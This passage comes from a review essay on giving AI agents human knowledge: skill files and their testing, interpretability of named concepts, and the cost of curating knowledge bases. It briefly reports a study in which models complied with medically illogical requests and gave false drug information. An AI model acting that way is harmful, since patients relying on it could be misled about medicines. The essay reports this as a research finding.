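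Khatri then examined the failures that came closest to passing. In one, the agent had to make a program renew its login credentials before they expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a login had failed. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but implemented the check incorrectly. A guide to the project's conventions wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the agents had the facts and needed better engineering. When Khatri reran these two tasks with both agents, neither agent passed a task with the context file that it had failed without it.

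This explanation is convincing for the cases Khatri describes, but the study is too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's calculation, a study of this size would fail to detect a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. It would usually miss an 11.6-point gain, the improvement that curated skills brought in software engineering, so the two results don't conflict.

A context file can also save time without changing whether the agent succeeds. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it while exploring the data, so it needs a proper test.

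### Skills revised on test results

The agents that wrote their own skills in SkillsBench had a serious handicap: they wrote each skill without ever learning whether it worked. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, supplied the missing execution feedback. Their system starts from a generic skill with no advice specific to the task, and an optimising agent then improves it in a loop:

1. It runs a second agent with the current skill on training tasks and reads the record of what happened.
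2. It works out why the attempts failed.
3. It writes one or two revised skills, each with a prediction of what the change will achieve.
4. It tests the revisions on validation tasks.
5. A separate reviewing agent rejects revisions that change nothing of substance, that the second agent never opens, or that are unusable.
6. The optimising agent chooses a skill and either continues or stops.

It can write up to four revisions of each skill. The optimising agent's own instructions are also a skill, which the system had already improved with the same loop.

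Tao and colleagues compared the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks. Every method used the same agent, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the agent attempted each task five times:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before it solved the task | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill for writing skills | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser | 54.5% |
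| Skill∞ before it improved its own instructions | 55.9% |
| Curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

A machine can therefore produce skills that outperform curated ones on average. The machine-produced skills also scored higher when Tao and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they replaced the harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

The comparison is uneven, though, because Tao and colleagues tuned only the machine's skills on task results. Under its starting instructions, the optimiser must read the training tasks' test programs and can consult the reference solutions as needed. In one task, for example, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, but it kept assigning shapes to the wrong part and placing them incorrectly. The optimiser found the rules for assigning and positioning shapes in the program that had generated the correct answers, and added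 them to the skill along with a ready-made script. The agent had failed every test run with the starting skill but passed all five with the new one.

The people who wrote the curated skills had no such loop. SkillsBench required them to write from existing expertise, and its checks were meant to reject any skill that gave away a solution. In an even comparison, human experts would see the records of failed runs, the tests and the reference solutions, and could revise each skill up to four times. Tao and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The experts' skills would probably improve, but nobody knows by how much.

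The machine's skills also contain human knowledge indirectly. People contributed SkillsBench's test programs and reference solutions, and an optimiser that studies this material is learning from the people who wrote it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks that software can score reliably. In a field without such tests, experts would have to write them before optimisation could start, and that could take as much expertise as writing a skill.

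The results differed widely between fields. With GPT-6 Luna, Skill∞ scored 92% on the five mathematics tasks, while curated skills scored 40%. Those five tasks account for about three points of Skill∞'s 4.3-point overall lead. On the other 78 tasks, Skill∞ averaged roughly 58.7% and curated skills 57.5%. Curated skills were well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). In finance, the agent did slightly worse with Skill∞'s skills than with none.

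Some of these differences are noise, since most changed size or direction with the other model or harness. Three patterns held in all three set-ups: Skill∞ led in software engineering and mathematics, and curated skills led in natural science. In the original SkillsBench results, curated skills had also added the least in the first two fields and the most in natural science. This fits the idea that experts contribute most where a model's training covers the work badly, and that a machine with good tests can manage without them where training covers it well.

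### Rewriting without feedback

Agents can also revise skills without any test results. Many organisations will be tempted to let them, because skills go out of date, people want to adapt them to new projects or shorten them, and there is often no suitable test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an expert's skill when a model repeatedly tries to improve it without test results in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*.

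The researchers gave each of six models a skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and told the model to find problems and improve the text. The model then repeated this on each new version, for thirty rounds in all. After several of these rounds, the researchers had an agent built on the same model attempt the SkillsBench tasks with the rewritten skills.

The first rewrite lowered the average pass rate by 7.1 points, and thirty rewrites lowered it by 14.6, from 40.2% to 25.7%. After thirty rewrites, all six agents did worse than with the original skill. Rewriting also lowered accuracy on two sets of questions that models answered in a single step with the skill provided. Accuracy on logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On medical calculations it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored with no skill.

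Most organisations would not allow thirty blind rewrites, but performance fell after just one, which is a practical warning. Guo and colleagues note that at least one agent product, Hermes Agent, by default edits skills without testing them.

To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers first estimated each model's prior, meaning what it would write about the subject unaided. They had the model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as a paragraph, list entry or block of code. For each item, another language model judged how many of the ten self-written skills stated the same thing. An item that none of the ten stated counted as outside the prior.

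Averaged over the models and the three sets of tasks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2% of the items that all ten self-written skills stated. The models were replacing the expert's particular advice with what they would have written anyway. If this happened to a skill for the flood task, it might lose the line naming the official distribution but would probably keep the instruction to check for missing data.

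An item counted as lost if its meaning had changed, so a model that corrected an expert's mistake would also have "lost" something. Guo and colleagues therefore tested whether the losses caused the poorer results, by putting lost items back into the skills after the thirtieth round. On SkillsBench, the pass rates were:

| Version of the skill | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
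| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| With lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5% |
| With the other lost items restored | 30.1% |
| With all lost items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others. This is strong evidence that losing expert content caused most of the performance drop. Guo and colleagues go further and conclude that the value of an expert's skill lies largely in what the model wouldn't write by itself.

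That conclusion needs some care, because the first group was also bigger. The reported loss rates imply that the average model had lost about 2,550 items outside its prior and about 1,430 others. Restoring items outside the prior recovered 3.4 points per thousand, and restoring the others recovered 3.1, which is nearly the same. On this reading, the items outside the prior mattered more mainly because the rewriting removed more of them. An agent may also benefit from a reminder of something it could have written itself.

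A model may also have knowledge that is outside its prior. A one-sentence topic gives it little to go on, and it might produce the same advice when given the actual task. But different models tend to leave out the same things. Of the 6,605 items in the SkillsBench skills, 1,866 were outside the prior of all six models, so using a different model for the rewriting is unlikely to preserve them.

Guo and colleagues used these findings to build SkillDiff, which keeps the expert's text unchanged but tags every item missing from all ten self-written skills. It also adds a note asking the agent to copy the tagged items into its plan word for word. The average pass rate on SkillsBench was 4.8 points higher than with the untagged originals. All six agents improved, by between 1.1 and 12.6 points, though 1.1 points is only one extra task out of 87. The method deserves a larger trial, especially as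 human editors could use the same list of items to see which lines to protect.

### Expert content, feedback and model strength

The GPT-6 Luna results give the best estimate of how much experts and feedback each contribute, because the agent and the tasks stayed the same. Skills that the agent wrote itself scored 42.9% or 48.0%, depending on the method. Curated skills scored 8 to 14 points higher, and skills that a machine revised using the results of trial runs scored 7 to 18 points higher, depending on the optimiser. Feedback can therefore make up for a lack of expert content on these tasks, provided somebody has supplied good tests.

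The obvious next step is to combine them by starting the optimiser from an expert's skill. Choosing whichever of Skill∞ and the curated skills did better in each field would give about 65% overall, compared with 60.7% for Skill∞ alone. This overstates the benefit of combining them, because it relies on choosing the winners after seeing the results, but an optimiser that started with the expert's knowledge might also do better than either source. Guo and colleagues' results suggest preventing the optimiser from deleting the expert's more unusual advice merely because the available tests don't cover it.

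Model strength has a less regular effect. Of the 18 SkillsBench configurations, the six with the lowest pass rates without skills gained 17.2 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the highest six 13.4. The weakest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points and opened its skills in fewer than half of its runs, so an agent needs some ability to use a skill. The strongest configurations may gain less because they have less left to learn. But newer models don't always gain less than their predecessors. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than Opus 4.7 (8.4 points against 11.1), while MiniMax M3 gained more than the earlier M2.7 (23.3 against 16.8).

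Newer models still benefit. Curated skills added 10.9 points for GPT-6 Luna. Guo and colleagues tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 from the autumn of 2026, and found that expert skills added about 15 points on the logic questions and nearly 9 on the medical calculations. None of these experiments included the most capable models available in December 2026, so the size of the benefit for them is unknown. A stronger model will need less advice about standard methods, such as which distribution hydrologists use, but it will still need information that its training data never contained, such as the rules of a particular hospital.

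## Do readable labels show what a system will do?

People who want AI systems to rely on readable knowledge usually hope that reading it will show them what the system will do. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a reason to doubt this. Programmers were naming parts of their programs after human abilities, such as UNDERSTAND, and he called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they described what the programmers hoped the code would do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the test he proposed, in which a programmer renames the main loop G0034 and sees whether anybody still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

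### Taking the names away

McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* gives the example of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

If a programmer renames the second term, this becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". Yudkowsky renames the other terms too, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could recover the original names from that expression, which could be about hamburgers.

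Even the label "is a" can mislead. McDermott spent three pages on its misuse, according to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine. For example, it means different things in "Fido is a dog" and "the dog is a species." English speakers adjust without noticing, but a program that follows both links in the same way will conclude that Fido is a species.

Logic doesn't escape the problem. Without its names, the rule that a cup must be upright to hold water looks like this:

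∀x ∀t [ G1(x) ∧ G2(x, t) → G3(x, t) ]

It could just as well mean that any lamp lit at a given time has power at that time. A program would derive the same consequences either way.

Lenat and colleagues made the same point about a medical rule in 1985 and hoped that Cyc's many connections between terms would help. More connections narrow down what a term could mean, and Byrnes's plan for matching Cyc's terms to a neural network depends on that. But if all the connected terms are codes as well, the reader only has more terms to decipher. Somebody has to link at least a few of them to something outside the knowledge base, such as a measurement or a camera image.

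### Wentworth's sprinkler

In 2022 John Wentworth extended the argument to structured models in general, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a well-known model of a wet pavement. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The whole model is a product of five small tables of probabilities:

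P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Here P(rain | season) means the probability of rain in a given season. A program can use the tables to calculate, for example, the probability that it has rained if the pavement is slippery.

Wentworth then keeps the mathematics and changes the names. Now the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well he sleeps, and sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. The program would run the same way. Wentworth concludes that the names make such models look interpretable, but that the real work of interpretability is connecting a model's parts to things in the world. He argues that checking that a node named "tree" reliably represents trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. He adds that people may be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach,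 because nobody thinks they understand an unnamed neuron.

Observations can still rule out some sets of names, but many others will fit. The formula implies that once you know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the chance that it is slippery. In the sleep version, it implies that exercise affects the next day's work only through sleep. If exercise also improved the work of people who had slept equally well, the formula would be wrong about sleep but could still be right about pavements.

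One commenter on the post thought Wentworth had treated two questions as one: how a model's parts combine to produce an answer, and what each part stands for. It is easier to follow how the parts combine in logical and probabilistic models, even if it is no easier to tell what each part stands for.

Wentworth and a commenter disagreed about whether a simple tree detector that looks for green pixels is interpretable. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because it doesn't really detect trees. The commenter called it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Both were right about the detector. Its name is wrong, but a person who ignores the name and reads the code can still predict when it will fail.

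Another commenter thought that people's labelling mistakes are easier to repair than those of an opaque learning process. Wentworth had already accepted that the problem is much worse in a machine-generated system than in a hand-written one of the same size. But he considered it unfair to compare a small hand-written model with a large learned one. Nobody can write by hand a model that does everything deep learning does, so a structured model would also have to learn most of its content, and that content would have no names.

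Large hand-built simulators are a partial answer to this. A commenter listed the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light, and GLEAMviz, which models epidemics. All three are useful, and people can maintain them even if no one fully understands any of them. But they are better evidence that people can edit such systems than that people can predict what they will do. A researcher can easily change the infection rate in an epidemic simulator, but has to run it to find out how many people will fall ill.

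Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong. A structured model with five unnamed parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but nobody could read either if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. A later essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, similarly attributes most of the difficulty to the complexity of what networks learn about rather than to the matrices that store it. This seems the most defensible version of the argument, since it explains why a sprinkler model is easy to follow without implying that a structured model of the whole world would be.

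### Correcting a concept to change an answer

With a concept bottleneck model, researchers can test a name by experiment. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from x-rays of the knee:

1. Radiologists label each training x-ray with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and with a grade for how severe the arthritis is.
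2. One network learns to predict the ten concepts from the x-ray.
3. A second, smaller network learns to predict the grade from the ten concept scores. It never receives the x-ray itself.
4. For a new patient, the first network produces the ten scores and the second turns them into a grade.
5. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that score, and the second network calculates a new grade.

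Developers can train the two networks separately or together. If they train them together, they minimise

error in the grade + λ × (total error in the ten concepts)

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts matters.

Using named concepts reduced accuracy little, if at all. On a scale from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. A similar model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

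Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the x-ray grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the corrections used true values from the dataset, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections would achieve, and a radiologist at work would make some mistakes.

Named concepts also made the bird model less dependent on backgrounds. CAIPI's users corrected the same kind of problem by marking the snow in a picture. Koh and colleagues placed each species against its own type of background in training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The error rate was 62.7% for the ordinary network and 48.2% for the jointly trained concept model. That is a real improvement, but the concept model still got nearly half the birds wrong, so it is hard to rely on.

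When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, so that the concepts hardly counted in training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The concept scores still had their medical names, but the second network had learned to use them for something else. Corrections also became less effective when the second network was a plain weighted sum, which is easier to read, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why.

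*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a newer version in which the bottleneck is a written caption, and a second model classifies the picture from the caption alone. In each of three datasets, the researchers took the 20 classes the system most often got wrong and added one correct concept to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, such as from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. But they chose the concept by looking up the right answer. A user who doesn't know what the flower is would have to notice the distinguishing feature unaided, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

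### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept's score can contain information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to recognise men in photographs and uses its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, so developers can easily miss it.

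Leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something else, can do harm in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One network scores concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks, and a second uses those scores to recommend treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Suppose the first network finds hints of spread and gives aggressive tumours a score of 0.93 if they haven't spread and 0.99 if they have. A doctor would read both scores as "aggressive", but the second network can treat the difference as a sign of spread. If the doctor corrects a wrong score of 0.05 to 1, meaning only that the tumour is aggressive, the system may recommend treatment for a cancer that has spread.

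Researchers measure leakage by comparing how much the true concept c and the network's score ĉ each reveal about the answer y:

leakage = I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

I stands for mutual information, measured in bits. If yes and no are equally likely, it takes one bit to settle the answer. If the true concept supplied 0.3 bits about the answer and the score supplied 0.7, then 0.4 bits would have leaked. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

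Parisini and colleagues found that these two measures predict well how models respond to corrections. They also showed leakage in a very small example, where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. When concept accuracy was given little weight in training, the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed a related measure and tested it mainly on artificial data.

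Some designs, such as concept embedding models, leave more room for leakage. These models represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's score. The lists differ from picture to picture, so they can hold much besides the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embedding models may be even less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score for leakage about the answer of 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, based on a single training run of each.

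A low leakage score can also mislead, because concepts that don't leak may still not explain the answer. A third design in *Measuring What Matters* scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second network receives it, which removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.99 but also removes genuine uncertainty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with rounded concepts start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. The paper instead uses a training penalty that discourages scores from carrying unnecessary information. The accuracy of models trained this way rose steadily with each corrected group of concepts.

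*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers another remedy and two good tests. In the first test, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer matched, and retrained the model. Any accuracy that remains must come from information the concepts aren't supposed to carry. In the second, they replaced the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something else in its scores. The new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. An earlier type, which gets its concepts without human labels, leaked heavily.

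*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In one experiment, a model restricted to 22 named concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model that also had 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%.

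Extra units like these can make a model ignore corrections. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong answers given when all the named concepts have their true values. The penalty favors using the named concepts wherever they help, and the extra units only for the rest. With this penalty, corrections improved the leaky model's answers, and its named concepts were about as accurate as those of the restricted model.

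Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most important inputs for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, which suggests that the models use the named concepts in similar ways. But this overlap doesn't show that the named concepts explain most of an answer. If 50 unnamed units are active and each counts a tenth as much as a major concept, together they count as much as five major concepts.

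This is a convincing defence of leaky models as systems people can correct, but a weaker defence of their explanations. A person who reads the 22 concepts can't see what raises accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a restricted model's explanation would be no more complete when the list of concepts has gaps. That is fair if users know the explanation is partial. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) sensibly distinguishes leakage about the answer, which can help if developers control it, from leakage from one concept into another, which is always undesirable.

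Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows even more clearly that people can have reliable controls over a network whose reasoning they mostly can't read. An ordinary network became correctable when its training included the same penalty, although nothing in training directly rewarded any neuron for matching a named concept. The neurons that stood in for concepts still came to match them fairly well.

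### Steerling, a language model with named concepts

Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to language. It built concepts into the structure of its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, before training it. The main description is *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), by the company's co-founder and chief executive, Adebayo. The company updated it in March 2026.

Steerling divides each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts that it was trained to represent, about 100,000 that it discovered during training, and a residual that covers the rest. The discovered concepts include British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. Adebayo says the model performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much text.

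An automated system called Atlas, not human annotators, attached the concept labels to the training text, so a mistake in Atlas could give thousands of passages the wrong label. As with the unnamed units in the bird model, it also matters how much of a typical prediction comes from the residual, but Adebayo gives no figure for this.

Steerling has a good answer to McDermott, because users can strengthen a concept and watch the output change. For example, they can turn a neutral prompt towards coffee or the law on landlords and tenants. If someone renamed the second concept G0034, a user could strengthen it, read the resulting text about leases and work out the name again. Yudkowsky's G1072 can't be tested this way. But the test shows only what the concept does when a user strengthens it, and the concept may also be active in passages that have nothing to do with leases.

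Adebayo reports that suppressing the responsible concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a bigger reduction than the company got by training the model on 10,000 labelled examples. This is encouraging evidence for editing, but more than a third of the harmful outputs remained, which suggests that the chosen concepts were only part of the cause.

Adebayo is right that explanations should do more than look sensible. When researchers replaced the last layer of an image network with random numbers, fifteen popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still produced plausible results. Sparse autoencoders with random features have also matched trained ones on several tests. Steerling's own explanations should have to pass similar tests, preferably run by people outside the company.

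### When instructions conflict with learned knowledge

If a skill's instruction matches what the model would have done anyway, the agent's behaviour can't show whether the instruction made any difference. The instruction's effect is easier to detect when it conflicts with what the model has learned.

Models often follow written text over their own knowledge, as happened when the SkillsBench flood skill named the right distribution. Adebayo cites a more worrying result, in which leading models complied with up to 100% of medically illogical requests and gave false information about drugs. Such a request might ask for a notice telling patients to replace a medicine with a "safer" one that is the same drug under another name. The 100% figure was the highest rate, and a model that complied may not have had the relevant knowledge. Still, the result suggests that an agent may follow a skill with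 a wrong dose as readily as one with the right dose.

In other cases, the text has too little effect. Guo and colleagues' SkillDiff improved results just by drawing agents' attention to expert advice that the models wouldn't have written themselves. The agents already had this advice but had evidently made too little use of it.

An operator can test whether an agent follows an instruction by temporarily changing it to something the agent wouldn't choose on its own. Suppose a hospital's skill tells the agent to alert a doctor if a patient's temperature is above 38.0°C. The operator could raise the threshold to 38.4°C and try the agent on invented patients at 38.2°C. If it still sends alerts, it isn't following the written threshold.

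A short test leaves a lot of uncertainty, however. If the agent obeys the new threshold in all 20 trials, it might still disobey as often as 14% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 200 successful trials, the limit falls to 1.5%. Even then, the result applies only to this instruction and to patients like those in the test.

### Thousands of readable rules

Rules that look sensible one at a time can still interfere with one another, like the two that kept a robot turning its cup. Some conflicts appear only among three or more rules. A hospital might have these three statements in its knowledge base:

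- A patient with a contagious infection must have a single room.
- A patient with chest pain must have a heart monitor.
- The single rooms have no heart monitors.

Any two of the three statements are consistent, so even a careful reader who compares them in pairs will find no conflict. But together they leave no suitable place in the hospital for a patient with both an infection and chest pain. What the system does with that patient depends on how the program handles contradictions, which none of the statements describes.

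The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. PUFF's 55 rules form 1,485 pairs and 26,235 groups of three. The largest ripple-down knowledge base, with about 16,000 rules, has about 128 million pairs. At ten seconds per pair and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 178 years to review them all.

Most of those pairs never interact, and good design can reduce the number that do. Ripple-down rules keep each exception local, whereas Cyc's designers wanted rules that would apply widely. An engineer who fixed a problem with oil by editing Cyc's rule about narrowing a pipe could therefore also change its answers about arteries and traffic.

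An important advantage of formal rules is that software can search them for conflicts. A solver could find the patient with no suitable room even if nobody had thought of that case. It can't do this directly for skills written in ordinary English, because how an agent resolves a conflict between two skills depends on its learned weights.

Tracing a decision after the fact is also easier than predicting one. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a decision tree that reproduced the behaviour of GPT-3. A person could trace any decision back through the tree, but would probably have to run it to see what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Being able to trace decisions may be enough for an investigator who wants to know why something went wrong, but it is not enough for an operator who has to approve the system beforehand.

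### What survives each test

Reading, predicting and editing hold up differently:

| Test | Reading | Predicting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names with codes | Fails unless something outside the system gives the parts meaning | Possible for a small program whose steps a person can follow | Possible, but hard to know which part to change |
| Correcting named concepts in a network | Partial, because scores can leak and lists of concepts have gaps | Unreliable if leaked information matters | Works well with suitable training |
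| Giving instructions that conflict with learned knowledge | Survives | Uncertain without trials | Often works, but each important change needs testing |
| Adding thousands of rules | Survives for each rule separately | Fails without running the system or searching for conflicts | Works, but may have distant side effects |

Human-supplied knowledge therefore helps people correct a system more than it helps them predict what it will do. To predict that, they mostly have to run the system on well-chosen cases, which readable knowledge can help them choose.

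## What curation and teaching cost

People who accept that written knowledge helps AI systems may object that it costs too much. They usually cite Cyc, but the published figures for its cost conflict, and most later projects spend their money differently.

### Cyc's bill

The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) cite an early estimate that 350 person-years and 250,000 rules would be enough for Cyc. By 1995, Lenat and colleagues had written about a million assertions in roughly 100 person-years. Around 2002, Stanford Magazine reported 600 person-years and $60 million. A few years later, Lenat counted about 1,000 person-years in *Computers versus Common Sense*. The Mannheim slides give the same figure for June 2017, along with a cost of $120 million. But Lenat (2019) told a conference that Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

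| Year | Person-years | Money | Assertions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100 | not given | about 1 million |
| about 2002 | 600 | $60 million | 1.5 million |
| about 2006 | about 1,000 | not given | not given |
| 2017 | about 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million |
| 2019 | 2,000 | $200 million | not given |

The last two rows can't both be right, because adding 1,000 person-years in two years would take 500 full-time staff. Lenat had 54 employees in 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), and Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a 50-person project. Fifty people working for 35 years would make 1,750 person-years, so the 2019 figure is probably more accurate. The dollar figures for 2002 and 2019 both come to exactly $100,000 per person-year, which suggests that somebody multiplied the labour by a round number instead of adding up actual spending.

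The number of assertions is harder still to interpret, because the counts probably don't measure the same thing throughout. Between 2002 and 2017 the number grew by 19.5 million. If that took 400 person-years, as the table implies, each staff member would have added an assertion every two and a half minutes on average, while also building reasoners and serving customers. Even 1,400 person-years would allow less than nine minutes per assertion.

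Dividing $120 million by 21 million assertions gives $5.71 each, and dividing $200 million by the 25 million that Cycorp claimed in 2021 gives $8. These averages include the cost of the software, and they make good work look expensive. In 1995 Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring", because a well-chosen general rule can replace a huge number of specific ones. For example, Cyc has to be able to infer that no moose is a mouse. Lenat and Marcus calculate that covering just the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take about a hundred million such rules. Cyc's staff instead pointed it to the standard biological classification and added one default rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Writing out all the pairs would have cut the cost per assertion to almost nothing without adding any knowledge.

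### The price of a fact

Researchers had often measured how much knowledge graphs covered and how accurate they were, but the Computing Community Consortium (2018) noted that nobody had analysed what they cost. It was reporting on a prize for Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, which tried to fill this gap. A triple is a single link in a knowledge graph, such as *Paris → capital of → France*. Paulheim estimated that a triple costs $2 to $6 when people write it and 1 to 15 cents when software extracts it:

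| Knowledge base | How people built it | Cost per triple or statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid staff wrote it | $5.71 |
| Freebase | Volunteers and staff edited it | $2.25 |
| NELL | Software read the web | 14.25 cents |
| DBpedia | Software extracted it from Wikipedia | 1.85 cents |
| YAGO | Software extracted it from Wikipedia and other sources | 0.83 cents |

The Cyc figure comes from the division above. For Freebase, Paulheim started from an estimate of the hours people had spent writing the English Wikipedia and worked out the time per sentence. He then assumed that entering a Freebase fact took as long as writing a sentence, and valued the time at the US minimum wage. For the extracted knowledge bases, he mainly estimated what it would cost to write the software, based on the amount of code.

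The Freebase estimate is the weakest. Freebase had about three billion facts, so at $2.25 each it would have cost nearly $7 billion. Much of its content came from other databases in bulk, which takes far less work than typing in facts one by one. The minimum wage, on the other hand, is too low for specialists.

The extracted triples look so cheap partly because Paulheim's estimate covers only the extraction. DBpedia's software copies facts from Wikipedia, where volunteers had already researched, written and debated them. The units also differ, since one Cyc rule can replace many triples, and the estimates don't adjust for errors. In NELL's first long run, only about 74% of the statements it collected were correct. At that accuracy, 14.25 cents per triple becomes about 19 cents per correct triple.

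These problems could easily throw off any of the figures by a factor of several, but they probably can't account for a gap of 15 to 250 times. In 2018, software was already much cheaper than people for collecting simple facts that someone had written down. The estimates are much weaker evidence about the cost of collecting knowledge that nobody had written down, which Cyc's staff and PUFF's engineers were trying to do.

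### Keeping knowledge up to date

XCON shows how much work can remain after the first version is finished. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used this expert system to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

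That is about 3,100 changes a year, or 12 every working day. If each took half a day to write and test, the changes alone would occupy about six people full time. At that rate, DEC's staff would make as many changes in two years as XCON had rules. XCON still performed well, but it became harder and harder to change, so DEC developed a new language called RIME and began writing XCON's successor in it.

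XCON's subject was unusually unstable, because a computer company keeps bringing out new parts. Blood tests change more slowly, and pathologists with 3,000 ripple-down rules needed only about ten hours a year or less for new ones after the first year. The yearly cost of maintenance is roughly

number of items × share that change each year × cost of a change

plus the cost of finding out which items need changing. The second part is easy to forget. Suppose a hospital has 200 agent skills, half of them need an hour's revision each year, and a specialist's time costs $120 an hour. The revisions cost $12,000. If a specialist also spends ten minutes on every skill each quarter to see whether it is still correct, that adds $16,000.

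Scientific databases have a similar problem because new papers keep appearing. Curators of EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, read papers and enter the findings. Its director, Peter Karp, calculated in *How much does curation cost?* (2016) that this had cost $219 per article over five years. That was 6 to 15% of what journals charged to publish an article with open access, and 0.088% of the estimated cost of the research behind it. Karp had an interest in showing that curation was cheap, since US research administrators had been worried about its cost. But even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be less than 0.3% of the estimated cost of the research.

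EcoCyc can justify spending $219 on an article because many biologists use the result. Skills often lose this advantage because people copy them instead of sharing one version. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected about 90,000 skill files from public code repositories and found that 27% were near-duplicates of others. One skill for making and editing PowerPoint files appeared word for word in 41 repositories. If its original writer corrects a mistake, the owner of each copy has to notice the correction and make it too.

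### When drafting is nearly free

Sha and colleagues also had language models draft 114,565 skills from about 55,000 papers, code repositories, web pages and forum posts. They say an expert may spend hours distilling a single skill from the literature, but they didn't measure this. If each skill took three hours at $120 an hour, experts would have needed about 170 working years and $41 million to write the same number.

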